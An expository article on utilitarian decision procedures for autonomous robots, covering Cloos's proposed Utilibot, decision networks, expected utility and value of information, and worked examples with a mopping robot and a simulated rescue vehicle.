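# Utilitarian decision procedures in autonomous robots: decision networks, one-shot choice and sequential planning

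## Background: the utilitarian calculation and the robot it was proposed for

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. An agent following a utilitarian decision procedure lists the actions open to it, adds up each action's effects on the well-being of everyone affected, and takes the action with the highest total. People rarely deliberate this way, but a computer might, and researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build machines that behave morally, have tried to write the procedure into software. In *The Utilibot Project*, Christopher Cloos (2005) proposed a design for a household robot that would weigh its actions by their effect on human health and safety.

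### The calculation

Act utilitarianism, which applies the test to individual actions, matters most for robots. Rule utilitarianism applies the test to types of action. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, an act utilitarian looks at the effects of Lincoln's assassination, while a rule utilitarian looks at the effects of killing in general. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found that nearly all the consequentialist ones, which judge actions by their results, use the act version.

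On the definition that Cloos adopts, an action is right if and only if no alternative produces more total utility. Utility here is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for someone. If $u_i(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ for person $i$, then $a$ is right when

$$\sum_i u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_i u_i(b) \quad \text{for every alternative } b.$$

Two actions can tie, in which case both are right. The formula gives no hint of how anyone should go about finding such an action. The literal procedure does, and Cloos describes it in five steps:

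1. Determine the situation.
2. List the possible actions.
3. For each action, work out the utility of its consequences for each person affected.
4. Sum those utilities.
5. Choose the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a robot can vacuum now or in an hour, in a flat where one person wants a clean floor and another is asleep. Vacuuming now is worth 4 to the first person and −7 to the second, a total of −3. Waiting is worth 2 and 0, a total of 2, so the robot waits. These numbers are invented, and the five steps don't include a way to find real ones. Adding the values also assumes that one person's 4 and another person's 7 measure the same thing.

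This kind of moral arithmetic goes back to the English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he found the principle of utility in Hume, Helvétius and Beccaria and gave it its systematic, secular form. In Chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he explains how to do the calculation. For each person whose interests an act affects, one assigns a value to every pleasure and pain the act produces, first the initial ones and then the later ones, and finds the balance. One then adds up the good balances and the bad balances separately and takes the difference.

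The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham adds "fecundity", the chance that a pleasure will bring more pleasures or a pain more pains, and "purity", the chance that it will not bring its opposite. The last factor is "extent", the number of people affected.

Bentham's sum determines whether a single act is good or bad on the whole. To use it to choose between acts, someone must calculate it for every alternative and pick the one with the highest score, which is what the five steps add. His list already accounts for uncertainty and delayed effects, which will cause most of a robot's difficulties. He did not expect anyone to work through the whole process before every moral judgement, but he wanted people to keep it in view as the exact method that their actual reasoning should approach.

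In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen described Jeremy, an early attempt to automate the utilitarian calculation. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the program calculates the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. Jeremy evaluates cases that a person has typed in, whereas a robot has to assemble the case from sensor data and then act on the result.

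### Adding probability

A robot cannot know in advance what its actions will lead to, so it needs a way to score an action with several possible outcomes. The standard score is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Suppose a robot finds its owner showing signs of a stroke and could offer an aspirin. If a clot caused the stroke (probability 0.85, say), giving the aspirin has a utility of +10. If a bleed caused it (probability 0.15), the aspirin worsens the bleeding and giving it has a utility of −100. The expected utility of giving the aspirin is therefore 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5. Withholding it has a utility of 0, so the robot should withhold it, even though the aspirin would probably help.

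Maximum expected utility (MEU) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility. It belongs to decision theory, which Cloos presents as combining probability theory, for what an agent should believe given its evidence, with utility theory, for how it ranks the possible outcomes. The rule itself has no moral content, so a robot whose utilities counted only square metres of clean floor could follow it exactly and still be dangerous. The rule becomes utilitarian when the utilities stand for people's well-being and the total covers everyone affected.

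Judging actions by their expected rather than actual results also changes what counts as a mistake. If the owner in the example did have a clot, the robot's choice turned out badly, but it was still the best choice given the evidence. Cloos uses this distinction to answer critics who say that utilitarianism demands omniscience. He argues that utility can be the criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an action right, while an agent uses a separate method to choose its actions.

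### What kind of problem a home is

In an episodic task, choices come in separate rounds, and nothing done in one round affects the next. A robot that picks cracked cups off a conveyor belt has an episodic task, because throwing away an uncracked cup doesn't affect the next one to arrive.

In a sequential task, each choice affects the choices that come later. Suppose a robot mops the kitchen just before its owner comes in to make tea. The immediate result, a clean floor, is good, but the owner is now about to cross a wet floor and the robot has fewer good options than before. Cloos classes the home as sequential, and he concedes that the literal procedure, even when a decision network (a graph of facts, actions and utilities) carries it out, finds the best action only for one-shot choices, so his design also includes a planner.

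His list of what makes a home difficult, which follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, has five more entries:

- The home is partly observable, since the robot's sensors miss things that bear on the choice, such as a person behind a closed door.
- It is random, or stochastic: the same action in the same circumstances can turn out differently.
- It is dynamic, meaning that it changes over time, including while the robot is still working out what to do.
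- It is continuous. Temperature and blood pressure vary smoothly and do not come in a handful of settings.
- It often contains several people, and the robot has to account for all of them.

Mopping a floor involves most of these difficulties. The robot does not know where its owner is or how fast the floor will dry, and the owner may change plans halfway through. Cloos suggests that the robot learn the household's foot traffic, consult the owner's calendar and, if still in doubt, ask whether the owner will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

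### The Utilibot

Cloos presented the design at a symposium on machine ethics that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held in autumn 2005. Other papers at the symposium included work on Asimov's laws of robotics, duty-based ethics for machines and whether robots should be utilitarians (AAAI, 2005).

Cloos bases the argument for a moral robot on household accidents, citing a 2004 report that put nonfatal unintentional injuries in United States homes at 12 million a year and listed falls, poisoning and fires or burns as the leading causes of fatal injury. Domestic robots were also becoming more common, with 1.2 million sold by 2003 and a forecast of 6.6 million by 2007. A robot that mops, cooks and handles cleaning products will repeatedly encounter situations in which people get hurt. The injury and sales figures show that homes are dangerous and that robots were spreading,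 but they do not cover injuries that robots cause or prevent, so the argument depends on a forecast about what such machines would come to do.

Engineers had already addressed this danger in Care-O-bot, a mobile robot for helping elderly and disabled people at home, by duplicating sensors, analyzing what would happen if a part failed, and limiting how the robot could move during certain actions. Cloos regards this as "hard coding" safety and doubts it will keep working as robots learn new tasks and behave in ways their programmers did not foresee. He wants a robot that can work out the safest course of action whatever it is doing.

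Cloos calls the alternative "safety through morality". The obvious objection came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had said that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to build one with the perception needed to apply ideas such as "injury" and "harm". Cloos responds with Brooks's own work, which had shown that a robot can behave intelligently without an overall understanding of its world, by combining many simple reactive controllers. He thinks a robot could likewise start to act ethically without grasping an ethical principle. The robot needs something to measure, so Cloos begins by treating well-being as proper functioning, above all physical health, and measures it by a person's vital signs. This avoids the problem of perceiving harm to the extent that harm shows up in a pulse or blood-pressure reading early enough to act on. A heart attack often will, but a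 hot burner left on doesn't affect anyone's vital signs until someone has been burned, so in that case the robot depends on what it has learned about household hazards.

Cloos planned three versions. Utilibot 1.0, the subject of most of the paper, would look after one person in a laboratory flat full of sensors, such as MIT's PlaceLab. The user would fill in a medical questionnaire and wear a NASA-developed monitor that transmits heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would watch for heart attack, stroke and disorders of heart rhythm. In an emergency it would contact the emergency services, give an aspirin, administer oxygen through a mask and transmit the vital signs. Cloos counts all four actions as non-threatening, but aspirin could worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Between emergencies the robot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen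 counter, and it would have to do so without causing a fall, a fire or a poisoning.

Utilibot 2.0 would move from vital signs to pleasure and pain, Bentham's measure, using a questionnaire on how healthy the user feels. It would also cope with faulty sensors and take on tasks that promote well-being directly, such as suggesting exercise or reading aloud. Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness. Because so much of happiness depends on other people, it would include a second person and use tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

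With only one user, step four of the literal procedure has a single term, that user's utility. Summing over everyone affected is what distinguishes utilitarianism from looking after a patient, but Cloos introduces it only in the third version, which he covers in one paragraph. The laboratory flat also removes most of the difficulty with hidden facts. Of the difficulties on his list, the sequential one is present in full from the first version on.

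Cloos describes his aim as sketching a potential implementation, and he does not report building a robot or running an experiment. He only proposes tests, such as having the user act out the symptoms of a stroke. Tolmeijer and colleagues, reviewing the field fifteen years later, thought the description read like "a realistic thought experiment" and listed it as having no evaluation, implementation details or code.

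Nobody seems to have built Cloos's robot since. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists no second paper on it by Cloos, whose publications there after 2005 are on knowledge, justified belief and moral responsibility. Other groups did build machines that choose actions by predicting their results. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) is a first-hand account of one with a "Consequence Engine", a running simulation of the robot and its surroundings that predicts what each action would lead to. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe experiments in which that robot had to keep a person, played by a second robot, from falling into a hole. It followed rules close to Asimov's and did not add up well-being. Their survey also covers a home robot from 2017 that scores each possible response to a request against Asimov's laws and chooses the one with the highest total. The survey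 records no evaluation of that robot either.

More recently, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) gives service robots a utility function "inspired by utilitarian ethics". The user sets an ethical profile with ranked dispositions, and the robot optimises according to it. This differs considerably from Bentham's approach, since one person's values set the scale for measuring everyone's outcomes.

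The Utilibot remains a proposal, so the evidence on it consists of arguments and what engineers know about the methods it borrows. Should a robot compute the whole sum of utility over everyone affected, a narrower stand-in such as one person's health, or no sum at all? How far ahead should it calculate, given that the best next action may depend on everything the robot does afterwards?

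## The case for running the calculation directly in a decision network

A robot could run the literal procedure, considering only the outcome of its next action and repeating the calculation after each action. A standard engineering tool for this is the decision network, also called an influence diagram. A designer specifies what the robot is unsure about, what it can do and how much each outcome is worth, and an algorithm finds the best action.

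### Nodes and tables

A decision network has three kinds of node, joined by arrows:

- A chance node stands for something outside the robot's control, such as whether it has an accident. It has a table of probabilities, which can depend on other nodes.
- A decision node holds the robot's options. It has no probabilities, because the robot chooses.
- A utility node has a table that gives a number for each combination of the facts and choices that matter.

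The textbook section *One-Off Decisions* presents a decision network for a delivery robot going to the mail room. The short route passes some stairs, where the robot has an accident with probability 0.2, compared with 0.01 on the long route. The robot can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight.

| Pads | Route | Utility with accident | Utility without | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
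| Yes | Short | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Yes | Long | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |
| No | Short | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| No | Long | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |

The first expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, and the others are calculated the same way. The algorithm discards any node that does not affect utility, averages over the chance nodes and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The robot puts on its pads and takes the short route, accepting a one-in-five chance of an accident because the pads make an accident much less damaging.

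The utilities have a precise meaning. The designer assigns 100 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then sets the utility of every other outcome by comparing it with a lottery between those two. A utility of 35 means that the designer would be equally content with that outcome for certain or with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. Without a test like this, a utility of 35 would only mean something like "fairly bad", and it would make no sense to average such numbers.

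### From the five steps to a network

Each step of the literal procedure has a counterpart in the network.

| Step | Part of the network |
|---|---|
| Determine the situation | Evidence: the facts the robot has observed |
| List the possible actions | The options in the decision node |
| Work out the utility of each action's consequences for each person | Probabilities of outcomes, given the action and the evidence, and one utility node per person |
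| Sum the utilities | The total of the utility nodes |
| Choose the highest | The option with the largest expected total |

In symbols, the robot picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a, e) \sum_i u_i(s),$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $s$ is a possible outcome and $u_i(s)$ is the utility of that outcome for person $i$. The inner sum adds up people's welfare in one outcome. The outer sum averages those totals over everything that might happen.

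Averaging utility over possible outcomes is arguably an addition to the moral theory. According to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), classic utilitarianism attaches no probabilities to outcomes, although expected utility fits well into its framework. That description doesn't seem to fit Bentham fully, since his list of factors includes certainty, but he gave no rule for averaging.

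Giving each person a separate utility node is also an extension, since the network in *One-Off Decisions* has only one. This doesn't change which action the robot chooses, because a single table could hold the totals, but it keeps the tables small. If an action affects twenty people, each through a different yes-or-no fact, a single table needs more than a million rows to cover every combination, while twenty separate tables need two rows each. Separate nodes also show who gains and who loses. The robot can work out each person's expected utility first and then add the results, because the order of addition makes no difference.

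Cloos also matches utilitarianism with decision networks. He writes that a decision network "houses the thrust of the utilitarian formulation", but he leaves aside whether any agent could account for every effect on everyone.

### Mopping the kitchen

In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a flat with a robot that can mop the kitchen now, wait, or ask Ben whether he is about to walk through. A mopped floor has a utility of 6 for Ana and 4 for Ben. There is a 0.3 probability that Ben will walk through while the floor is wet, and if he does, a 0.1 probability that he will fall. A fall has a utility of −500.

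The chance that mopping leads to a fall is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 500 = 15. Mopping therefore scores 6 + 4 − 15 = −5. Waiting scores 0 and asking scores −1, because it bothers Ben, so the robot waits.

Splitting the total by person shows why. Mopping is worth 6 to Ana and 4 − 15 = −11 to Ben, so Ben bears all the risk for a benefit that goes mostly to Ana. The calculation also shows what would change the decision. If $p$ is the probability that Ben walks through, mopping scores 10 − 50$p$, which is above zero when $p$ is below 0.2. Someone who thinks the robot is too cautious can check whether Ben walks through as often as the network assumes. They can also question the −500, because at −300 mopping would score 10 − 9 = 1 and the robot would mop.

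### Jeremy's arithmetic

Jeremy, the 2004 utilitarian program, is close to the bare procedure. According to *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), the user describes each action, names each person it affects, and estimates roughly how pleasant or unpleasant the action will be for that person and how likely that is. Jeremy converts the pleasantness estimate to a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the likelihood estimate to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each pair of numbers, adds the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

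Other writers include duration in the formula. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Jeremy multiplies intensity, duration and probability, and *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) attributes the same product to the group's 2004 paper. That version is closer to Bentham, who also counted duration. The 2006 account mentions no question about duration and describes the program as having "simplified input requirements", so the program's makers may have left duration out to reduce what the user had to enter.

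Anderson and colleagues think that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than a person can. It would calculate strictly where people estimate, be impartial, and be able to consider all possible actions. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the stronger claim that a machine computes utility more reliably than humans ever could.

The point about arithmetic is true but minor, because the sums are the easy part. In the kitchen example, a user of Jeremy might enter Ana's clean floor as somewhat pleasurable and very likely, which gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and Ben's fall as very displeasurable and not very likely, which gives −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. Mopping then scores 0.4 and waiting scores 0, so Jeremy recommends mopping. The multiplication is correct, but Jeremy's worst grade is only twice as bad as its mild one, so a serious fall can never outweigh a clean floor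 by anything like 500 to 6. The lowest grade of likelihood overstates the 3% risk almost sevenfold, and even that doesn't make up the difference.

Impartiality is a more substantial advantage. The formula gives Ben's utilities the same weight as Ana's, even if Ana bought the robot, whereas a person in her position might favour herself. But someone has to decide who gets a utility node, and even a serious injury to a visitor without one is left out of the total. People who supply their own numbers can also exaggerate, and reporting a mild annoyance as "very displeasurable" doubles its weight in Jeremy's total. So the calculation is impartial among the people it includes, provided that their numbers are honest and measure the same thing.

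Jeremy compares only the actions the user types in, and a robot compares only the options in its decision node. Any other option, such as putting up a wet-floor sign, gets no score unless somebody adds it.

Anderson and colleagues abandoned the theory for a different reason. They judged it consistent, complete and potentially practical, but thought it conflicted with ethicists' intuitions because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* gives a milder case with the same structure, in which one group is humiliated for everybody else's pleasure. Better sensors or faster computers would not resolve either objection, because both apply even to a perfect calculation. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), Anderson and Anderson credited their early work with establishing that a program can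 compute the correct action according to a well-known ethical theory. That fairly describes what Jeremy achieved, but it leaves open whether the theory's answer is right.

Supporters can reply that the alternatives are harder to program. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* makes this argument for a version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences, and says that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. The later work of Anderson and colleagues is some evidence against this. Their program MedEthEx weighs three medical duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. It deals with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. It learned a principle from four of the 18 possible cases, and the principle covered the rest. So duties can be programmed,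 at least in a small domain where ethicists already agree on the answers. A utilitarian program doesn't need such agreement on cases, but someone has to supply its utilities.

### The Utilibot's network and its numbers

The Utilibot has to gather its own data, so Cloos gives its decision network three main inputs.

The first, the User Network, models the user's health. It links causes to effects with probabilities such as P(Stroke | Hypertension). The designers take these probabilities from experts, case studies and statistical reports, then adjust them to the user's medical history. The robot can query the network for, for example, the probability of a stroke in someone with high blood pressure, a previous stroke, numbness and an abnormal heart trace.

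The Environment Network does the same for the home. It holds probabilities such as P(Fall | WetFloor) and a map of where the dangerous products are and where injuries are likely. The Task Network supplies the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. For example, heating water requires water and a hot stove, and produces hot water. When the situation calls for tea, the robot adds the tea-making actions as decision nodes.

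Together, these inputs describe the situation, the actions and the consequences. Cloos uses a dynamic decision network, which repeats its variables for successive moments and links each copy to the next. This lets the robot predict the person's likely next state of health. As new readings arrive, the robot updates its estimates with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the present state and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence.

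Cloos proposes a utility scale on which −1000 is death and +1000 is optimal vital signs. If a body temperature of 108°F is fatal, it gets −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might get −800. Five vital signs with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, too many to score one by one. Cloos therefore uses a multiattribute utility function, which scores outcomes by their separate features. If the scores can be added together, the designer needs only 50 numbers. This works only when the value of each reading doesn't depend on the others, and sometimes it does. A racing pulse that would be harmless after exercise is alarming when blood pressure is falling. The designer has to score readings that interact like this as a group.

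Cloos argues that the scale is not arbitrary, because healthy values such as a blood pressure of 120/80 are facts about the species. This fixes the two ends of the scale but not the scores between them. If 98.6°F scores +1000 and 108°F scores −1000, then on a straight line between them 104°F would score about −150, far from −800.

The lottery test from *One-Off Decisions* exposes a worse problem. On this scale, −800 means that a high fever is exactly as bad as a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect vital signs. Suppose a treatment kills 85% of patients and restores the rest to perfect health. Its expected utility is −850 + 150 = −700, which is higher than −800, so a robot using these numbers would give the treatment to someone with a high fever. If the fever were moved to −150, the robot would still accept a risk of death above 50%. Cloos offers −800 only as an illustration, and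 his robot has no such treatment. Still, the example shows that a reading's distance from normal is a poor guide to how much risk of death is worth taking to correct it.

This example also best shows why inspectable numbers are useful, because anyone with the table can find the mistake by hand before the robot touches a patient. That would be much harder if the same preference were embedded in the robot's learned behaviour. Inspection can also reveal dubious aims. *One-Off Decisions* gives the example of aircraft maintenance, where the utility function often maximises the company's profit and treats accidents as a cost, rather than maximising safety as one might hope. Writing the utilities down lets people object to specific ones, though it doesn't make them good.

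### Choosing between two people

Utilibot 1.0 has only one user, so it never has to weigh one person's interests against another's. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* describes a robot that does. In the paper's example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy.

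Alice and Bob have both told the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much precedence various conditions deserve. Alice gives 4 to having a small child, 3 to urgency and 2 to old age. Bob gives the same conditions 5, 3 and 4. By Alice's ranks, her own claim is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's is worth 2. By Bob's ranks, her claim is worth 5 + 3 = 8 and his is worth 4.

The robot then bargains with itself, taking each user's side in turn and disclosing one more condition with each offer. It accepts an offer when the disclosed conditions score higher on the other user's ranks than that user's own full claim. Bob's age scores 2 on Alice's ranks, below the 7 for her full claim, so the robot rejects his first offer. If it next discloses Alice's child, that condition scores 5 on Bob's ranks, above the 4 for his full claim, so the robot accepts on Bob's behalf and continues to the bathroom.

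The robot in this current design makes a one-shot choice, because all the rounds of bargaining belong to a single decision about a single interruption, even though the paper describes its method as avoiding a "one-shot global optimization". The robot doesn't consider who might interrupt next, and once it has decided, it deletes the data of the user who lost.

In other respects the framework does less than the full formula, since it uses no probabilities and never adds Alice's valuation to Bob's. Adding them would give 15 to 6 in Alice's favour, the same result as the bargaining. The two methods can give different results when each user's ranks favour that user's own claim. The bargaining then ends without agreement and the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served, whereas a total could still favour one user.

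The researchers tested the framework in simulation with ten fictional users. They had each user in all 45 possible pairs interrupt the other once, and worked out the expected results of these 90 cases by hand. The program's output matched every expected result, and repeated runs gave identical results. This is good evidence that the robot applies its rule consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rule is fair, because the researchers derived the expected results from the same profiles and did not ask real users what they thought of the decisions.

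The Utilibot might be a little less consistent, because a particle filter relies on random samples and two runs on the same readings can give slightly different probabilities. This matters when two options are nearly tied. If the robot estimated Ben's chance of walking through the kitchen at 0.19 on one run and 0.21 on the next, it would mop the first time and wait the second.

In the tests, a decision took about 1 second in the smallest cases and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds in the largest, which had 100 ranked considerations. Starting the software for the interrupting user took roughly 1 second of that. The delay is short enough for someone waiting for directions. But adding up ranks takes far less computation than averaging over outcomes, whose number can double with every uncertain yes-or-no fact, so these times are weak evidence of how fast a full decision network would run.

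### Recalculating at every moment

A robot that makes one-shot choices can still run the network again whenever its evidence changes, and this may be the best argument for keeping the network simple. Suppose Ben goes out and the robot hears the front door close. The probability that he walks through the kitchen drops from 0.3 to, say, 0.02. Mopping now scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot starts mopping. Nobody had to write a rule about mopping while Ben is out, and the robot didn't have to predict that he would leave.

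A robot that cares for elderly people already works in this kind of loop. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, explains that the robot chooses its behaviour "at any given time" by sorting its possible actions by ethical preference and taking the top one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), by the same researchers, reports running the approach on both a simulated robot and a real one. The robot compares actions by how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, using a principle learned from cases, and does not total anyone's welfare. It shows that a physical robot can choose by ranking its actions afresh each time, but does not show whether a utilitarian total would rank them well. In principle, a designer could rank actions by that total instead and keep the rest of the loop unchanged.

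Recalculation works best when actions are short or easy to undo. Suppose Ben comes home early, while the robot is halfway across the kitchen, and heads straight for the kettle. The robot can take the wet floor as evidence and run the network again, but stopping is no longer worth 0. Ben now has a one-in-ten chance of falling whether the robot carries on or not, which is an expected loss of 50. The robot can choose the best remaining action, perhaps a warning if the designer has listed one, but it can't undo the wet floor.

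Running the network more often doesn't lead the robot to ask Ben about his plans either. Asking scores −1 and waiting scores 0 on every run, because an answer would help only with the robot's next action, which the calculation doesn't include.

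## Why one-shot choice fails when later choices matter

Asking Ben about his plans is the best thing the robot in Ana and Ben's kitchen could do, but it never asks, because asking loses a point and achieves nothing by itself. Cloos gives the general reason. The literal utilitarian procedure and a decision network used alone both find the option with the maximum expected utility (MEU) for one-shot decisions, he writes, but they "fall short when the MEU depends on a sequence of decisions".

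Maximising expected utility is still the right rule when one choice leads to another, but the utilities must account for what happens after the immediate outcome.

### Where the utilities stop

*One-Off Decisions* states the rule with a condition: an agent that acts for only one step should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The textbook's delivery robot shows why the condition matters. Taking the short route with pads has an expected utility of 83, and taking the long route without pads has 79.2, but these figures cover a single trip. Suppose that any accident also puts the robot out of service for the rest of the day, and that the deliveries it then misses are worth $L$. With a 0.2 chance of an accident, the short route's expected utility becomes 83 − 0.2$L$. The long route has a 0.01 chance, so its expected utility becomes 79.2 − 0.01$L$. The two are equal when $L$ is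 20, and the robot should take the long route when $L$ is higher. The rule and the probabilities are the same as before, but the utilities now include the deliveries missed later in the day.

In general, let $u(s')$ be the utility of an immediate outcome $s'$. Let $V(s')$ be the expected utility of everything that comes after it, assuming that the robot chooses well from then on. One-shot choice picks the action that maximises

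$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, u(s'),$$

when it should maximise

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,\big[u(s') + V(s')\big].$$

The two formulas always agree if the expected value of $V$ is the same for every action, as it is for the robot sorting cups on a conveyor belt. They can also agree when this value differs slightly between actions, because a large immediate advantage outweighs a small later loss. One-shot choice goes wrong when a different action would gain more in later utility than it would lose in immediate utility.

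In a footnote, Cloos draws the same distinction between a state's reward, which is its short-term value, and its utility, which accounts for all the states likely to follow. A network whose utility nodes held $u + V$ would choose correctly, but it would depend on a separate calculation of $V$, which his planner performs.

His remark slightly understates what decision networks can do, though. A network can contain later decisions as well as the present one, and a designer can put whole plans into a single decision node. One of the robot's options could be "ask Ben, then mop only if he is staying out". With two possible answers and a choice of mopping or waiting after each, the robot has four plans to compare. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers and 256 plans, so listing whole plans works only for small problems.

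### What a question is worth

Suppose Ben answers truthfully and keeps to what he says. There is a 0.7 probability that he is staying out, in which case the robot mops and scores 10. If he is going to walk through, mopping would score 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −40, so the robot waits and scores 0. Asking costs 1. The whole plan is worth

$$-1 + 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 6,$$

compared with 0 for waiting and −5 for mopping straight away. One-shot choice counts only the −1.

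Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its value of information. It is the expected utility of the best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\, \max_a EU(a \mid o) \;-\; \max_a EU(a),$$

where $o$ is a possible answer. In the kitchen this comes to 7 − 0 = 7, before subtracting the cost of asking, so the robot should ask as long as the question costs less than 7.

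The value of information is never negative for a robot that can ignore what it hears. It is zero when no answer would change what the robot does. If a fall had a utility of −80 instead of −500, mopping would score 10 − 8 = 2 even if Ben were certain to walk through. The robot would then mop regardless of Ben's answer, so asking would bother him without improving its choice.

Adding a fixed bonus to the utility of asking does not rescue one-shot choice, because the value of the answer changes with the chance that Ben walks through. A bonus of 7 is correct when that chance is 0.3. If Ben starts taking out pans for dinner and the chance rises to 0.95, the answer is worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. That is less than the 1 point the robot loses by asking, so it should wait. With the fixed bonus, asking still scores −1 + 7 = 6 against 0 for waiting, so the robot asks. In this kitchen the value of information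 peaks at 8 when the chance is 0.2, where mopping and waiting tie. It falls on either side because the best action is more certain.

Ben may also be unreliable. Suppose he sometimes says he won't walk through when he will. Each time he does this, the robot mops, with an expected utility of −40. If he makes this mistake on a quarter of the occasions when he is going to walk through, his answer is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 40 = 4. If he makes it on half of them, his answer is worth 1, which equals the utility lost by asking.

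Cloos's robot, the Utilibot, often relies on asking questions. Besides asking about the kitchen, it would ask a person with a suspected heart attack about "crushing chest pain". That question helps the person only through the treatment that the answer leads to. The kitchen question also helps only through what the robot does next, so the Utilibot needs its planner even to mop one floor sensibly.

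The same calculation applies when a machine is unsure about values instead of facts. Van Otterlo (2018), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, describes a deliberately silly problem called "cake or death". An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 each to baking a cake and killing three people being the ethical thing to do. Baking scores 1 if baking is ethical, and killing scores 3 if killing is ethical, so baking is worth 0.5 and killing is worth 1.5. Asking first lets the agent do whichever is ethical, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. A one-shot agent kills three people on an even chance of being right, although it could have asked without penalty. Looking ahead helps only if the utilities are sensible. Van Otterlo notes that if asking carries a large penalty, such as −20, killing becomes the best option again.

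In his other example, which is closer to household robotics, a robot has to fetch a valuable object from a room that has a 0.5 chance of being on fire. If there is a fire, the short route takes the robot through it, with a 0.7 chance of damage. The long route is safe for the robot but leaves a 0.05 chance that a fire will ruin the object. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Committing to the short route scores 5.625 and to the long route 5.6, while asking scores 7.675.

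Nearly all the benefit of the asking option comes from checking whether the room is on fire. Under this option, the robot asks about the owner's priorities only if there is a fire and otherwise takes the short route, while the other options fix the route in advance. A robot that never asked, but took the short route when there was no fire and the long route when there was, would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 7.6. Asking therefore adds only 0.075 after its penalty of 0.5 is subtracted. Checking for fire is also a way of gathering information, and a one-shot robot would skip it too if it carried any penalty.

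### Actions that close off better ones

An action can have the best immediate result and still use up the time or space that a better action needed. This happens often in an experiment in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), although the experiment was designed to study when a machine should depart from its orders.

The setting is a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid. A vehicle collects victims and takes them to a safe haven in one corner. It holds at most two people and must reach each victim before a deadline. Some cells are hazard zones, which the vehicle can enter but is supposed to avoid. The user assigns it one victim to rescue at the start, and it may come across others on the way.

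The study compares five agents that plan in the same way but differ in what can make them change the plan. The "amoral" agent goes to the assigned victim. The utilitarian agent also makes detours to pick up other victims. The deontic agent, named after ethics that judges actions by rules, makes no detours and stays out of hazards. A fourth agent combines detours with hazard avoidance, and the "dutiful" agent does the same but refuses any detour that would make it miss the assigned victim.

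The utilitarian agent scores a state of the world with the formula

$$U = 100 \times \text{rescued} + 50 \times \text{carrying} - 100 \times \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}.$$

When the robot comes within five cells of another victim, it projects the state $s'$ in which it has driven to that person and picked them up. If $U(s')$ is higher than $U(s)$, the score of its present state, it makes the detour.

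In the paper's illustration, the user has assigned the vehicle to pick up John, and it passes near Sheila. Suppose she is five clear steps away. Having her aboard adds 50 and the 5 units of time needed to reach her subtract 5, so the projected state scores 45 more than the present one. The projection ends when she is picked up, while John is still alive, so the formula deducts nothing for him even if the detour has made it impossible to reach him in time. The −100 for his death enters the score later, when the vehicle can no longer prevent it.

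The rule has another defect besides its short horizon. It compares the detour with the present state instead of with driving on. Suppose four of the five steps to Sheila go through a hazard zone where each step takes six units of time. The detour then takes 25 units and gains at most 25 points. Driving on to pick up John, ten clear steps away, would gain 40. The agent still makes the detour because 25 is greater than zero. The literal utilitarian procedure would avoid this mistake because its last step compares the alternatives.

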